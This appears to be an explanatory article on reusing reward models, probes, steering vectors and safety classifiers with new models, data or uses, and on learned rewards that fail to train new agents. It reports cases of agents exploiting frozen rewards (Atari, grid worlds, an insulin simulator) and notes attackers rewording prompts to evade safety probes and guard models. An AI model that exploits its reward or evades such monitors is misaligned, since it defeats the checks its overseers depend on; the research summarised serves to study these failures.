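# Reusing reward models, probes, steering vectors and safety classifiers beyond the model they were validated with

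## Testing a reward model, probe or classifier only with the model it was built for

Developers of large language models use smaller learned components with each model. A reward model scores the language model's text, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. A probe reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers the model computes internally. A steering vector changes those numbers to change the model's behaviour. A safety classifier screens the model's inputs or outputs. The term "artifact" covers all four, but not the AI model they are used with.

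Developers usually test a reward model, probe or classifier with the same model, data and task they used to build it. Other people then apply it to a newer model, to different text, or to a purpose that relies on it more heavily. Whether the original score still holds has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. Some of these tools perform almost as well in the new setting, while others fail despite doing very well in their first test.

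### Four kinds of artifact and their usual tests

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt x, mark the better one in each pair, and fit the scores r so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

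Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses matters. Equal scores mean each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. The usual test is a benchmark of fixed responses. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones, and mainly measures how often the reward model ranks the right one first. Guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, averaged 78.4, with 94.0 on safety and 50.0 on following precise instructions. In work on simulated robots and small artificial environments, the reward model is instead used to train an agent, called the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies mostly judged the reward model by how well the agent trained alongside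 it performed.

Probes take activations as input, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and an offset to get a score, w · x + b. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained somewhat more elaborate probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers ordinarily test a probe on labelled prompts that were not used to train it. Kramár and colleagues also drew their test prompts from different distributions than their training prompts, instead of randomly splitting one dataset.

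A steering vector is a list of numbers as long as the activations at one layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which the activation h becomes h + λv, where v is the vector and λ its strength. One of the paper's examples makes a model answer with the opposite of a word. Researchers run the model on prompts that each contain ten solved examples, average the output of each selected attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between words) across the prompts, and add the averages together. They then insert the sum while the model reads a prompt without examples. The vector works if the model then gives the opposite. The paper observes that most steering studies report such results for only a few models. Even for those models, averages can hide failures on individual samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering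 Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a net positive effect for all seven types of prompt tested, but the effect on individual samples was often the opposite of the one intended.

The safety classifiers are mostly guard models, separate language models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives English results for one such model, Qwen3Guard, on seven public sets of labelled prompts and five of labelled responses. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a much smaller classifier, uses four of the same five response sets. In its strict mode, which counts borderline text as unsafe, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 100.0 on the HarmBench prompts and 68.9 on the ToxicChat prompts. These are F1 scores, percentages that drop when a classifier misses unsafe text or flags safe text. The same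 guard model's score can therefore differ by about 30 points between public test sets, even before anyone uses it in a new setting.

### What a held-out test set keeps fixed

Let V(a; M, D, U) be the value of an artifact a that works with model M on data D in use U. This value is whatever the test measures, such as accuracy or the size of a steering effect, averaged over the data. The original context is the combination M₀, D₀, U₀ in which the builders made and first tested the artifact. Any other combination is a new context.

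A held-out test set consists of examples from D₀ that the builders kept out of training. It protects against memorisation, since an artifact that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on it. It also gives an estimate of V(a; M₀, D₀, U₀) that becomes more precise as examples are added. But the model, the source of the data and the use stay the same, so even a million examples would not measure V(a; M₁, D₀, U₀), the value with some other model M₁.

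Reuse therefore also assumes that the score in the new context would be close to the original score, or at least high enough for the purpose. That may well be true, but a good held-out score with the original model is not the right kind of evidence for it.

### Another model, other inputs, a heavier use

A probe can fail on a new model because each of its weights corresponds to one position in the original model's activation vector. If the new model's vectors are longer or shorter, the probe cannot run. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that a probe may fail even when the lengths match, because the two models may lay out their activations along different axes. Reusing the probe then requires converting one layout into the other. Reuse seems more likely to work on a successor, a model made by training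 an existing one further, because it starts from the old layout. Without conversion, reuse still depends on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the successor preserves the old representation closely enough for a fixed linear classifier to keep separating the same two classes. Steering vectors depend on the layout in the same way.

Reward models and guard models take text as input, so they run with any language model. But a new model's responses may differ in length, style or typical mistakes from those the artifact was trained on. If they do, changing M also changes D.

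These tools can also fail when the model stays the same but the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalise to long ones, and they had to design new kinds of probe to handle them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists changed prompts among the conditions under which steering vectors generalise poorly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on Gemma-3 12B, a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting where it was applied, and much less on the setting it was built from. In one comparison, the vectors built from each dataset worked only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Testing only on GPQA would have missed the failures on other datasets, which is a reason to test a vector where it will be used.

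A shift to heavier use of a reward model is harder to spot, because the model and the prompts can stay the same. The lightest use is to score responses that already exist. Best-of-N sampling is a heavier use, in which the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning is heavier still, because it repeatedly updates the policy's weights to earn higher scores. A hypothetical reward model that grossly overrates one response in a hundred would look excellent on a benchmark. But among 100 independent samples for one prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and best-of-N sampling would favour it. In reinforcement learning, the policy would also learn to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, so the data D would shift towards the reward model's errors.

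*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models as judges of responses, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed about equally on three reward-model benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests. The benchmark scores did not predict this difference, though a single pair of judges cannot show how often it happens. Probes and guard models face similar pressure when users reword a request until it gets past the filter. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way.

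### Measuring what survives the move

A transfer test measures how well an artifact works in a new context, either unchanged or after a mechanical conversion, such as mapping one model's activation layout to another's. AUC (also written AUROC) is the common measure for probes and classifiers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as an unsafe prompt, receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

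The number needs something to stand next to. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 with its own model and 0.80 with another. The probe may have suffered in the move, or the second model may represent the property less clearly, in which case no probe would do much better there. A native artifact, one that researchers build afresh in the new context, separates the two explanations. Retention is the transferred artifact's score above chance divided by the native artifact's score above chance. In an invented example with a native AUC of 0.90 and a transferred AUC of 0.80,

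retention = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 75%.

Bakker and Louizos report their results as such a ratio, as do Alpman and Altun (2026) in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. Tsatsos prefers to convert each AUC into the distance between the two classes, measured in units of their spread, and divide those distances. That method gives about 66% instead of 75% for the invented figures, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

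Retention can exceed 100%, because the native artifact used as the reference may itself be mediocre. If the native artifact barely beats chance, dividing by its score produces noise. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), which moves steering vectors between models fine-tuned from the same base, therefore reports no ratio where a vector extracted directly from the target model has an effect of 0.1 or less. A detector can also have high retention and still perform poorly. When Alpman and Altun applied transferred probes to documents of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with hidden malicious instructions, the AUC was only 0.72 to 0.76. Probes trained on the target model itself reached 0.77. Both kinds of probe were trained on short texts, and the long documents hurt their performance more than the change of model did. A simple classifier that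 counts words did better than either, with 0.84.

AUC also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, the score above which a filter raises the alarm. Recall is the share of unsafe examples above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe examples above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Thresholds transfer poorly between datasets, as Tsatsos found with four probes trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions ("How can I kill a Python process?") use the same alarming words as harmful ones. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another public set, OR-Bench, even though the model was the same.

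Alpman and Altun found the opposite error. A threshold they set to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset gave 31% on the safe prompts of XSTest with transferred probes and 27% with native ones. They recommend setting the threshold on harmless text from the new context and comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate. A probe with a high AUC can still have much lower recall than a native probe. After an attacker with 20 queries searched for prompt endings that would evade detection, the transferred probe still had an AUC of 0.95, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 50% of the attacks, compared with 83% for a native probe.

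### Why people reuse artifacts, and when they need no transfer test

Much of the appeal of reuse is that it saves work. Bakker and Louizos note that a new model may require labelled activations, a choice of layer, and another probe that must be fitted and validated. Models are also replaced quickly, and each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. Sometimes rebuilding is impossible because the owner has deleted the training texts, may not share them for privacy reasons, or is an outside vendor. Developers may also want to reuse a probe on new kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, because training directly on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

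Reward models are easy to reuse because anyone can download them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model from the open GLM-4.5-Air-Base. For the last of eight stages, the team took the reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, without collecting any new human labels. They put this stage last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and starting late gives the policy less time to exploit it. The reuse helped on the benchmark they chose for it, raising the model's win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6% to 53.0%.

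Not everyone needs a transfer test. McKinney and colleagues grant that someone who only wants a passable policy for the exact training environment can keep the agent and discard the learned reward. It then doesn't matter whether the reward could train a second agent. Teams that rebuild their probe for every model don't need a transfer test either. Alpman and Altun, who study transfer, consider that retraining on the new model takes few resources and is usually preferable as long as the labelled texts still exist. Each new probe is then tested on held-out data with the model it will monitor, and that test is sufficient as long as the inputs and the use also stay the same.

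## Learned rewards that fail to train a second agent

People usually keep a learned reward to train another agent later, such as one with a larger network or a robot whose body has changed. The reward must then describe the task well enough to teach an agent from scratch. McKinney and colleagues tested this in what should be the easiest case, with the same environment and learning algorithm and only a different random start for the new agent. The new agents often did badly, even where the original agent had done well.

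### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning repeats four steps. An agent acts in the environment, at first randomly, and a program stores short stretches of its behaviour, called segments. A labeller compares pairs of segments and marks the better one in each. The program then fits a reward function r to these labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn more of the fitted reward, and the loop starts again with the improved agent.

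The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also turns a text reward model's scores into preference probabilities. Here a segment's score is the sum of r(s, a, s′) over its steps, where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. If two 50-step segments differ by 0.02 in reward per step, their scores differ by 1, and the model gives a 73% probability that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Fitting adjusts r until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. States that appear in no segment don't affect the fit, so the network's rewards for them are not checked against any label.

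In these experiments, the labeller was a program that sampled its labels from the same formula, using the ground-truth reward. The labels were therefore noisy but free of human bias, and the formula described them exactly. If the learned reward was still poor, there had to be another cause, such as which segments the program was given to label.

McKinney and colleagues call the agent inside the loop the sampler because it supplies the segments. When the loop ends, they freeze the reward and use it to train a second agent, the relearner, from random initial weights. They then score both agents with the ground-truth reward. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler scores well but the relearner scores poorly.

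The sampler trained on a series of rewards, each corrected after the labeller had seen what the previous one led to, and it kept the skills it learned along the way. The relearner trains only on the last reward in the series.

### A better first agent and a worse second one

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a cost for effort. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, so a larger budget only gave the sampler more training between rounds of labels. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each of the ten rewards.

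With larger budgets, the agents trained alongside the reward (samplers) performed better, but the second agents trained on the learned reward (relearners) performed worse. The usual practice of choosing a reward by its sampler's performance would therefore have selected the reward least suited to reuse.

One possible reason is the mix of segments used to fit the reward. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the segments came from behaviour that already earned a high true reward, because the sampler became good early and produced little bad behaviour after that. In a run with 1 million steps, the segments covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A relearner starts by flailing and has to progress to running, but a reward fitted almost entirely to good running is based on few comparisons from that transition. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it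 fits the trend, but other differences between the runs could have contributed.

### High rewards where the first agent never went

A second experiment, in a grid world called "stay inside", shows the problem more directly. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns its true reward by staying inside. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside.

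With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a return near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so the ensemble's benefit could not be seen in their scores.

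An invented example with similar proportions shows how this happens. Suppose the learned reward inside is 10 per step, which is correct. In the 200 cells outside, which the sampler never visited, the network's outputs are essentially random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Each of these cells has only a 0.6% chance of getting a reward above 10, but there is a 71% chance that at least one of them does. An agent that fully optimises the learned reward will then go to such a cell and stay there.

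Averaging five networks whose errors are independent would cut the standard deviation from 4 to 1.8 and the chance of such a cell to about two in a million. Real ensemble members learn from overlapping data and share some of their errors. If half of the variance is common to all five, the chance is about 12%, still far below 71%. The average is no more accurate about the outside than a single network, but it produces fewer extreme values, which are the only ones that can lead the agent out.

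The sampler avoids this problem because either it never visits the overrated cell, or it does and the cell appears in the next batch of segments, where the labeller marks it down. A relearner with a frozen reward has no labeller to correct the rating.

These tasks are simple (the true reward in HalfCheetah, for example, is close to a linear function of the network's inputs), and McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not be the right remedies at a larger scale. More sampler training also did not noticeably harm the relearners in another grid world, which had 10 by 10 cells and a reward in one corner. Their explanation is that in a world this small, the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, so that a relearner can only match it, or explores too little for reward learning to work at all. In either case, reward learning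 is unlikely to produce a reward that is just good enough for the first agent.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

The same test gave similar results five years earlier, on harder tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without showing them the game score. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of under two seconds. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

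The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, even though it had a finished reward from the start and the original agent trained on half-trained ones. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

A new agent can play poorly because the reward is bad or because the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour the reward would have scored highly. Ibarz and colleagues could tell these causes apart by plotting the predicted reward next to the real game score. In these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, so the algorithm was working and the reward was wrong. The plots show only one run per game, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

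Exploits also appeared when the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, but they didn't last, because once an exploit became common, it showed up in the clips and the labeller could mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback. The original success therefore depended on both the reward model and a labeller who kept correcting it, but only the reward model can be reused. Anyone who downloads a finished reward model to train a language model also gets it without the labeller.

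### How a reward can contain the old environment

The agents discussed so far all learned in the environment the reward came from. Changing the environment can cause a further problem, even if the reward is perfectly accurate for the original one. Researchers analyzed this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons.

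The trouble is that many different rewards lead to the same best behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, by which future rewards count for less. Over an episode these terms cancel, because each state's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and that is the same whatever the agent does. The best policy therefore doesn't change. This is called reward shaping, and no number of demonstrations from that one environment can show whether a learned reward contains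 it.

Shaping does no harm as long as the potential is that of the state the agent really reaches. But suppose the reward function sees only the state and the action. In an environment without randomness, the action determines the next state, T(s, a), so the function can still learn the shaped version:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The reward now includes T, the layout of the old environment. If the layout changes, the reward for an action is still based on where that action used to lead.

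An agent at a fork can go left to a goal room or right to an empty room. Leaving either room ends the episode, with a true reward of 1 from the goal room and 0 from the empty room. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 1 in the goal room and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for going left and 0 for going right. For leaving the goal room it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, so shaping has moved all the credit from leaving the goal room to going left. If the two exits of the fork are then swapped, a learned reward that keeps these values for each action still favors going left, which now leads to the empty room.

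| Layout | Choice at the fork | Room reached | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left | Goal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Original | Right | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | Left | Empty | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped | Right | Goal | 0.9 | 0 |

The learned reward works correctly in the original layout, so a relearner trained there would go to the goal. In the swapped layout, the same reward leads the agent to the empty room. A relearning test in the original layout would therefore not reveal this problem.

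Whether the learned reward still works after this particular change depends on how strongly it is shaped. If the potential in the goal room is c instead of 1, the learned returns after the swap are 0.9c for left and 0.9(1 − c) for right, so the agent chooses the wrong direction only if c is above one half.

If the reward function took the actual next state as a third input, the shaping term could use the room the agent enters. But in the original layout, going left never led to the empty room, so the learned reward for that combination would be as unconstrained as the rewards for the outside cells in "stay inside".

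### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed a different remedy, making the reward depend only on the state. At the fork, such a reward can favor going left only by scoring the goal room above the empty room, not by crediting the turn itself. That scoring is still correct after the swap.

Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the expert. The classifier's score contains g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where the h terms are meant to absorb any shaping. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g as the reward. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant, and so carries over to any environment with the same states.

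The proof requires the states of the training environment to be sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must join all the states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition that is easier to calculate for discount factors close to 1. It is enough for the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix.

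Fu and colleagues also trained new agents in changed environments. In small random worlds with 16 states, agents trained on the state-only reward learned the best policy after the researchers replaced all the transition probabilities. Agents trained on a reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze, the researchers moved the wall so the agent had to go round it on the other side. Agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the rewards that included actions encouraged agents to take the old path, which was now blocked.

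The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The state-only reward taught the damaged ant to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs, for an average score of 130.3 over five runs. A policy that had imitated the expert on the intact ant scored −58.8 when copied to the damaged one. The transferred reward worked far better than the transferred policy, but its score was only about 41% of the 315.5 achieved by training a damaged ant on the true reward.

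The restriction also lowers performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, without transfer, the unrestricted version of the algorithm scored 1,839.8 and the state-only version scored 891.9. The true reward there includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward can't represent it directly.

### Learning from more than one environment

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in several environments. At the fork, two are enough. Write L and R for the learned rewards of turning left and right, and G and E for those of leaving the goal room and the empty room. An expert who goes left in the original layout shows that

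L + 0.9G > R + 0.9E,

and one who goes right in the swapped layout shows that

R + 0.9G > L + 0.9E.

Adding the two lines cancels L and R and leaves G > E. The misleading reward in the table had G and E both equal to 0, so the second demonstration rules it out.

Earlier work had shown in general that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to infer a reward that transfers. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are expensive. Their bound on the error in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks with more expert demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

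The researchers tested each method in random worlds of 20 states, using 100 demonstrations. They then trained agents on the learned reward in 1,000 unseen worlds and recorded the largest shortfall from the best possible return. When all 100 demonstrations came from a single world, the shortfall was 0.182. Spreading them evenly over ten quite different worlds cut it to 0.032, and active selection, which chooses the most informative world each time, reduced it slightly further, to 0.029. Active selection helped more with a more uneven set of ten worlds, where the shortfall was 0.126, compared with 0.196 for even spreading.

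Copying the expert's behaviour from one world gave a smaller shortfall (0.151) than learning a reward from one world (0.182). In this experiment, learning a reward beat copying only when the reward came from several worlds, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it should transfer where copied behaviour doesn't. The results cover small worlds that a computer can solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards for future work.

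Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether to freeze the reward at all. They compare two ways of using demonstrations from one environment to find a policy for another. The first estimates the reward, freezes it, and then solves the new environment, while the second solves for both at once. The two methods agree with unlimited data, but with limited data the first passes errors from the original environment directly into the new policy. The joint method cancels that effect to first order, and results from a sepsis treatment simulator supported the comparison. However, the joint method needs data from the new environment while it is still learning the reward, so it has to run again for every new environment and loses the work that reusing a reward would save.

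### Rewards that did train new agents

Some learned rewards have worked well in new settings. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trained simulated robots to pick up and place objects, open cabinet doors and turn taps, across more than 1,000 task variants. It learned a reward on some variants, then used that reward to train new agents from scratch on objects those variants had not included. These agents learned faster and performed better than agents rewarded only for completing the task. On some tasks, they matched agents trained on hand-written rewards.

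Mu and colleagues designed their reward for reuse by training a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the agent gets. In adversarial imitation, the classifier is trained to tell the agent from the expert. If the agent learns to imitate the expert perfectly, the classifier ends up giving everything a score of one half, which provides no signal for training a second agent.

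The reward's design also limits the harm that errors in the learned term can do. Each task has stages, such as grasping the handle and then pulling the door open, and the simulator reports which stage the robot is in. The reward is the stage number plus a learned term between −1/3 and 1/3, so even a badly overrated state scores less than every state in the next stage. The overrated cells in "stay inside" had no such limit. But the new task still has to supply the stage number, so only the guidance within a stage transfers.

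A reward can also be wrong and still train good agents. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for stepping onto a goal block. They tested their learned reward on edited images and found that it gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which in the original world happens exactly when the agent is standing on the only one. In a new world with two goal blocks, a block always remains in view, and the learned reward fell to about 0 at the goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, and agents trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues point out that in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks, the agent would head straight for that object.

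In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer tested something close to that case with a reward that came from an automated search instead of human judgements. The search adjusted twelve numbers that describe growing needs and determine how much an agent gains by relieving them through seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them and opening doors. Metoyer then froze the numbers and added the resulting reward to the task's own reward on a task that the search had not used. This helped new agents, but only 4 of 20 solved the task, compared with 20 of 20 for a hand-designed reward that used events specific to that task. Metoyer also added an action to one of the original tasks that reset all the needs and so gave the agent the reward immediately. The average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with no added reward. The search had never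 included such an action, so it had not selected against rewards that could be exploited this way.

These cases also show why it is hard to predict the outcome without training a new agent. Judging a learned reward by its distance from the true one can lead us to expect failures that don't happen. The learned reward in the two-goal world had completely different values from the true reward but still worked. In McKinney and colleagues' small corner-reward world, training the sampler for longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale, but the relearners did not perform worse.

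Accuracy on held-out comparisons can overstate how well a reward will train a policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports rewards with over 99% test accuracy that sometimes fail to produce good policies. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to reach a target. The learned reward scored an arm that reached the target above one that only folded up in 96.6% of such pairs. But it scored an arm that folded up and then spun around far above one that reached the target.

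### A newer check on repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the relearning test on a different kind of learned reward. Their method starts from a reward that a person has written and that agents exploit. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, for instance, the written reward puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, and the agent sacrifices the patient's health to save money. The method leaves the written reward in place and learns a correction to add to it:

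r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is trained on comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training objective keeps g close to zero on both behaviours. If the written reward ranks them wrongly, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. As a result, g mainly corrects the reward for behaviour that the written reward overrates.

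Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, citing McKinney and colleagues, froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents with different random seeds. The new agents came close to the best achievable return in all three simulations tested (motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment). Relearning therefore doesn't always fail when a reward comes from comparisons. The written part of the reward may help, because it still gives sensible values in many situations the comparisons don't cover, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The experiment used three seeds per simulation and kept the environment and learning algorithm the same.

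Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also let the new agents train for much longer than any agent had trained during the repair. In the traffic simulation the results stayed as good or improved, and in the pandemic simulation they improved. In the insulin simulation the return under the true objective eventually fell. A longer run gives the agent more chances to find behaviour that no comparison covered, which would explain the decline, but they don't establish the cause. They advise training a new agent on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as during the repair. Anyone who kept the insulin reward to train a stronger agent for longer would have to collect more comparisons.

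## Reward models picked from a leaderboard

Training a new agent is the most direct test of a learned reward, but it takes a full training run for every candidate. Language model developers can instead download a reward model chosen by its benchmark score. Scoring an eight-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that the score was a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For training a policy, the score only separated very bad reward models from decent ones, and the highest-scoring reward model they trained with barely improved its policy.

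### How RewardBench 2 arrives at a score

The benchmark's 1,865 prompts fall into six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). Wrong answers in the factuality domain contain errors that are often small and deep in the text, while those in the focus domain drift off the question. Prompts for precise instruction following add a condition, such as answering without the letter u.

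Each prompt in the first five domains has one right answer among four, but prompts in the ties domain, such as "name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. The domain's score therefore also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

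The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt. Reward models with opposite strengths can also get similar averages. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on Tulu and another on Skywork, two collections of human and AI preferences, starting from the same language model. The Tulu model scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on focus, while the Skywork model scored 62.9 and 93.7. Their overall scores were about three points apart, at 63.5 and 66.7.

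### Picking one answer out of sixteen

For the selection test, the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public test sets, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the picks. The reward models' average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

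The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The benchmark can still rank two decent reward models in the wrong order. For example, one with a benchmark score of 66.7 averaged 50.0 as a selector, while another with a score of 60.0 averaged 53.6.

Malik and colleagues used a single model to generate all the answers, and deliberately chose a fairly weak one. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered little which one a reward model picked. A reward model's results on one test set then no longer predicted its results on another. The correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from conditions chosen to make differences between reward models visible. Someone selecting answers from a strong model on similar tasks might gain little from a better reward model, and the ranking of reward models could be different.

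### Training a policy with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models. They averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks, keeping the best checkpoint (saved model state) from several training settings. The model scored 54.1 before PPO. A version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

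Nine of the reward models had the same origins as the policy. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT or a further-trained version of it, and their training data included the prompts used for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three deliberately bad reward models, trained on preference data with flipped labels, produced policies that scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark can rule out a bad reward model, but above a score of about 50 it didn't predict which reward model would produce the better policy.

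The other five reward models had high benchmark scores but did worse in training. The table shows three of them next to two from the first group. The last two columns average different tasks, so their values are comparable only within each column.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
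| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The first and fourth rows are the most informative pair because their reward models differed only in the starting model. Both used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored five points higher on the benchmark and was also better at picking answers, but it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the one built on Tulu. The third row shows a smaller loss when the starting model matched but the reward model had not been trained on the prompts used for PPO.

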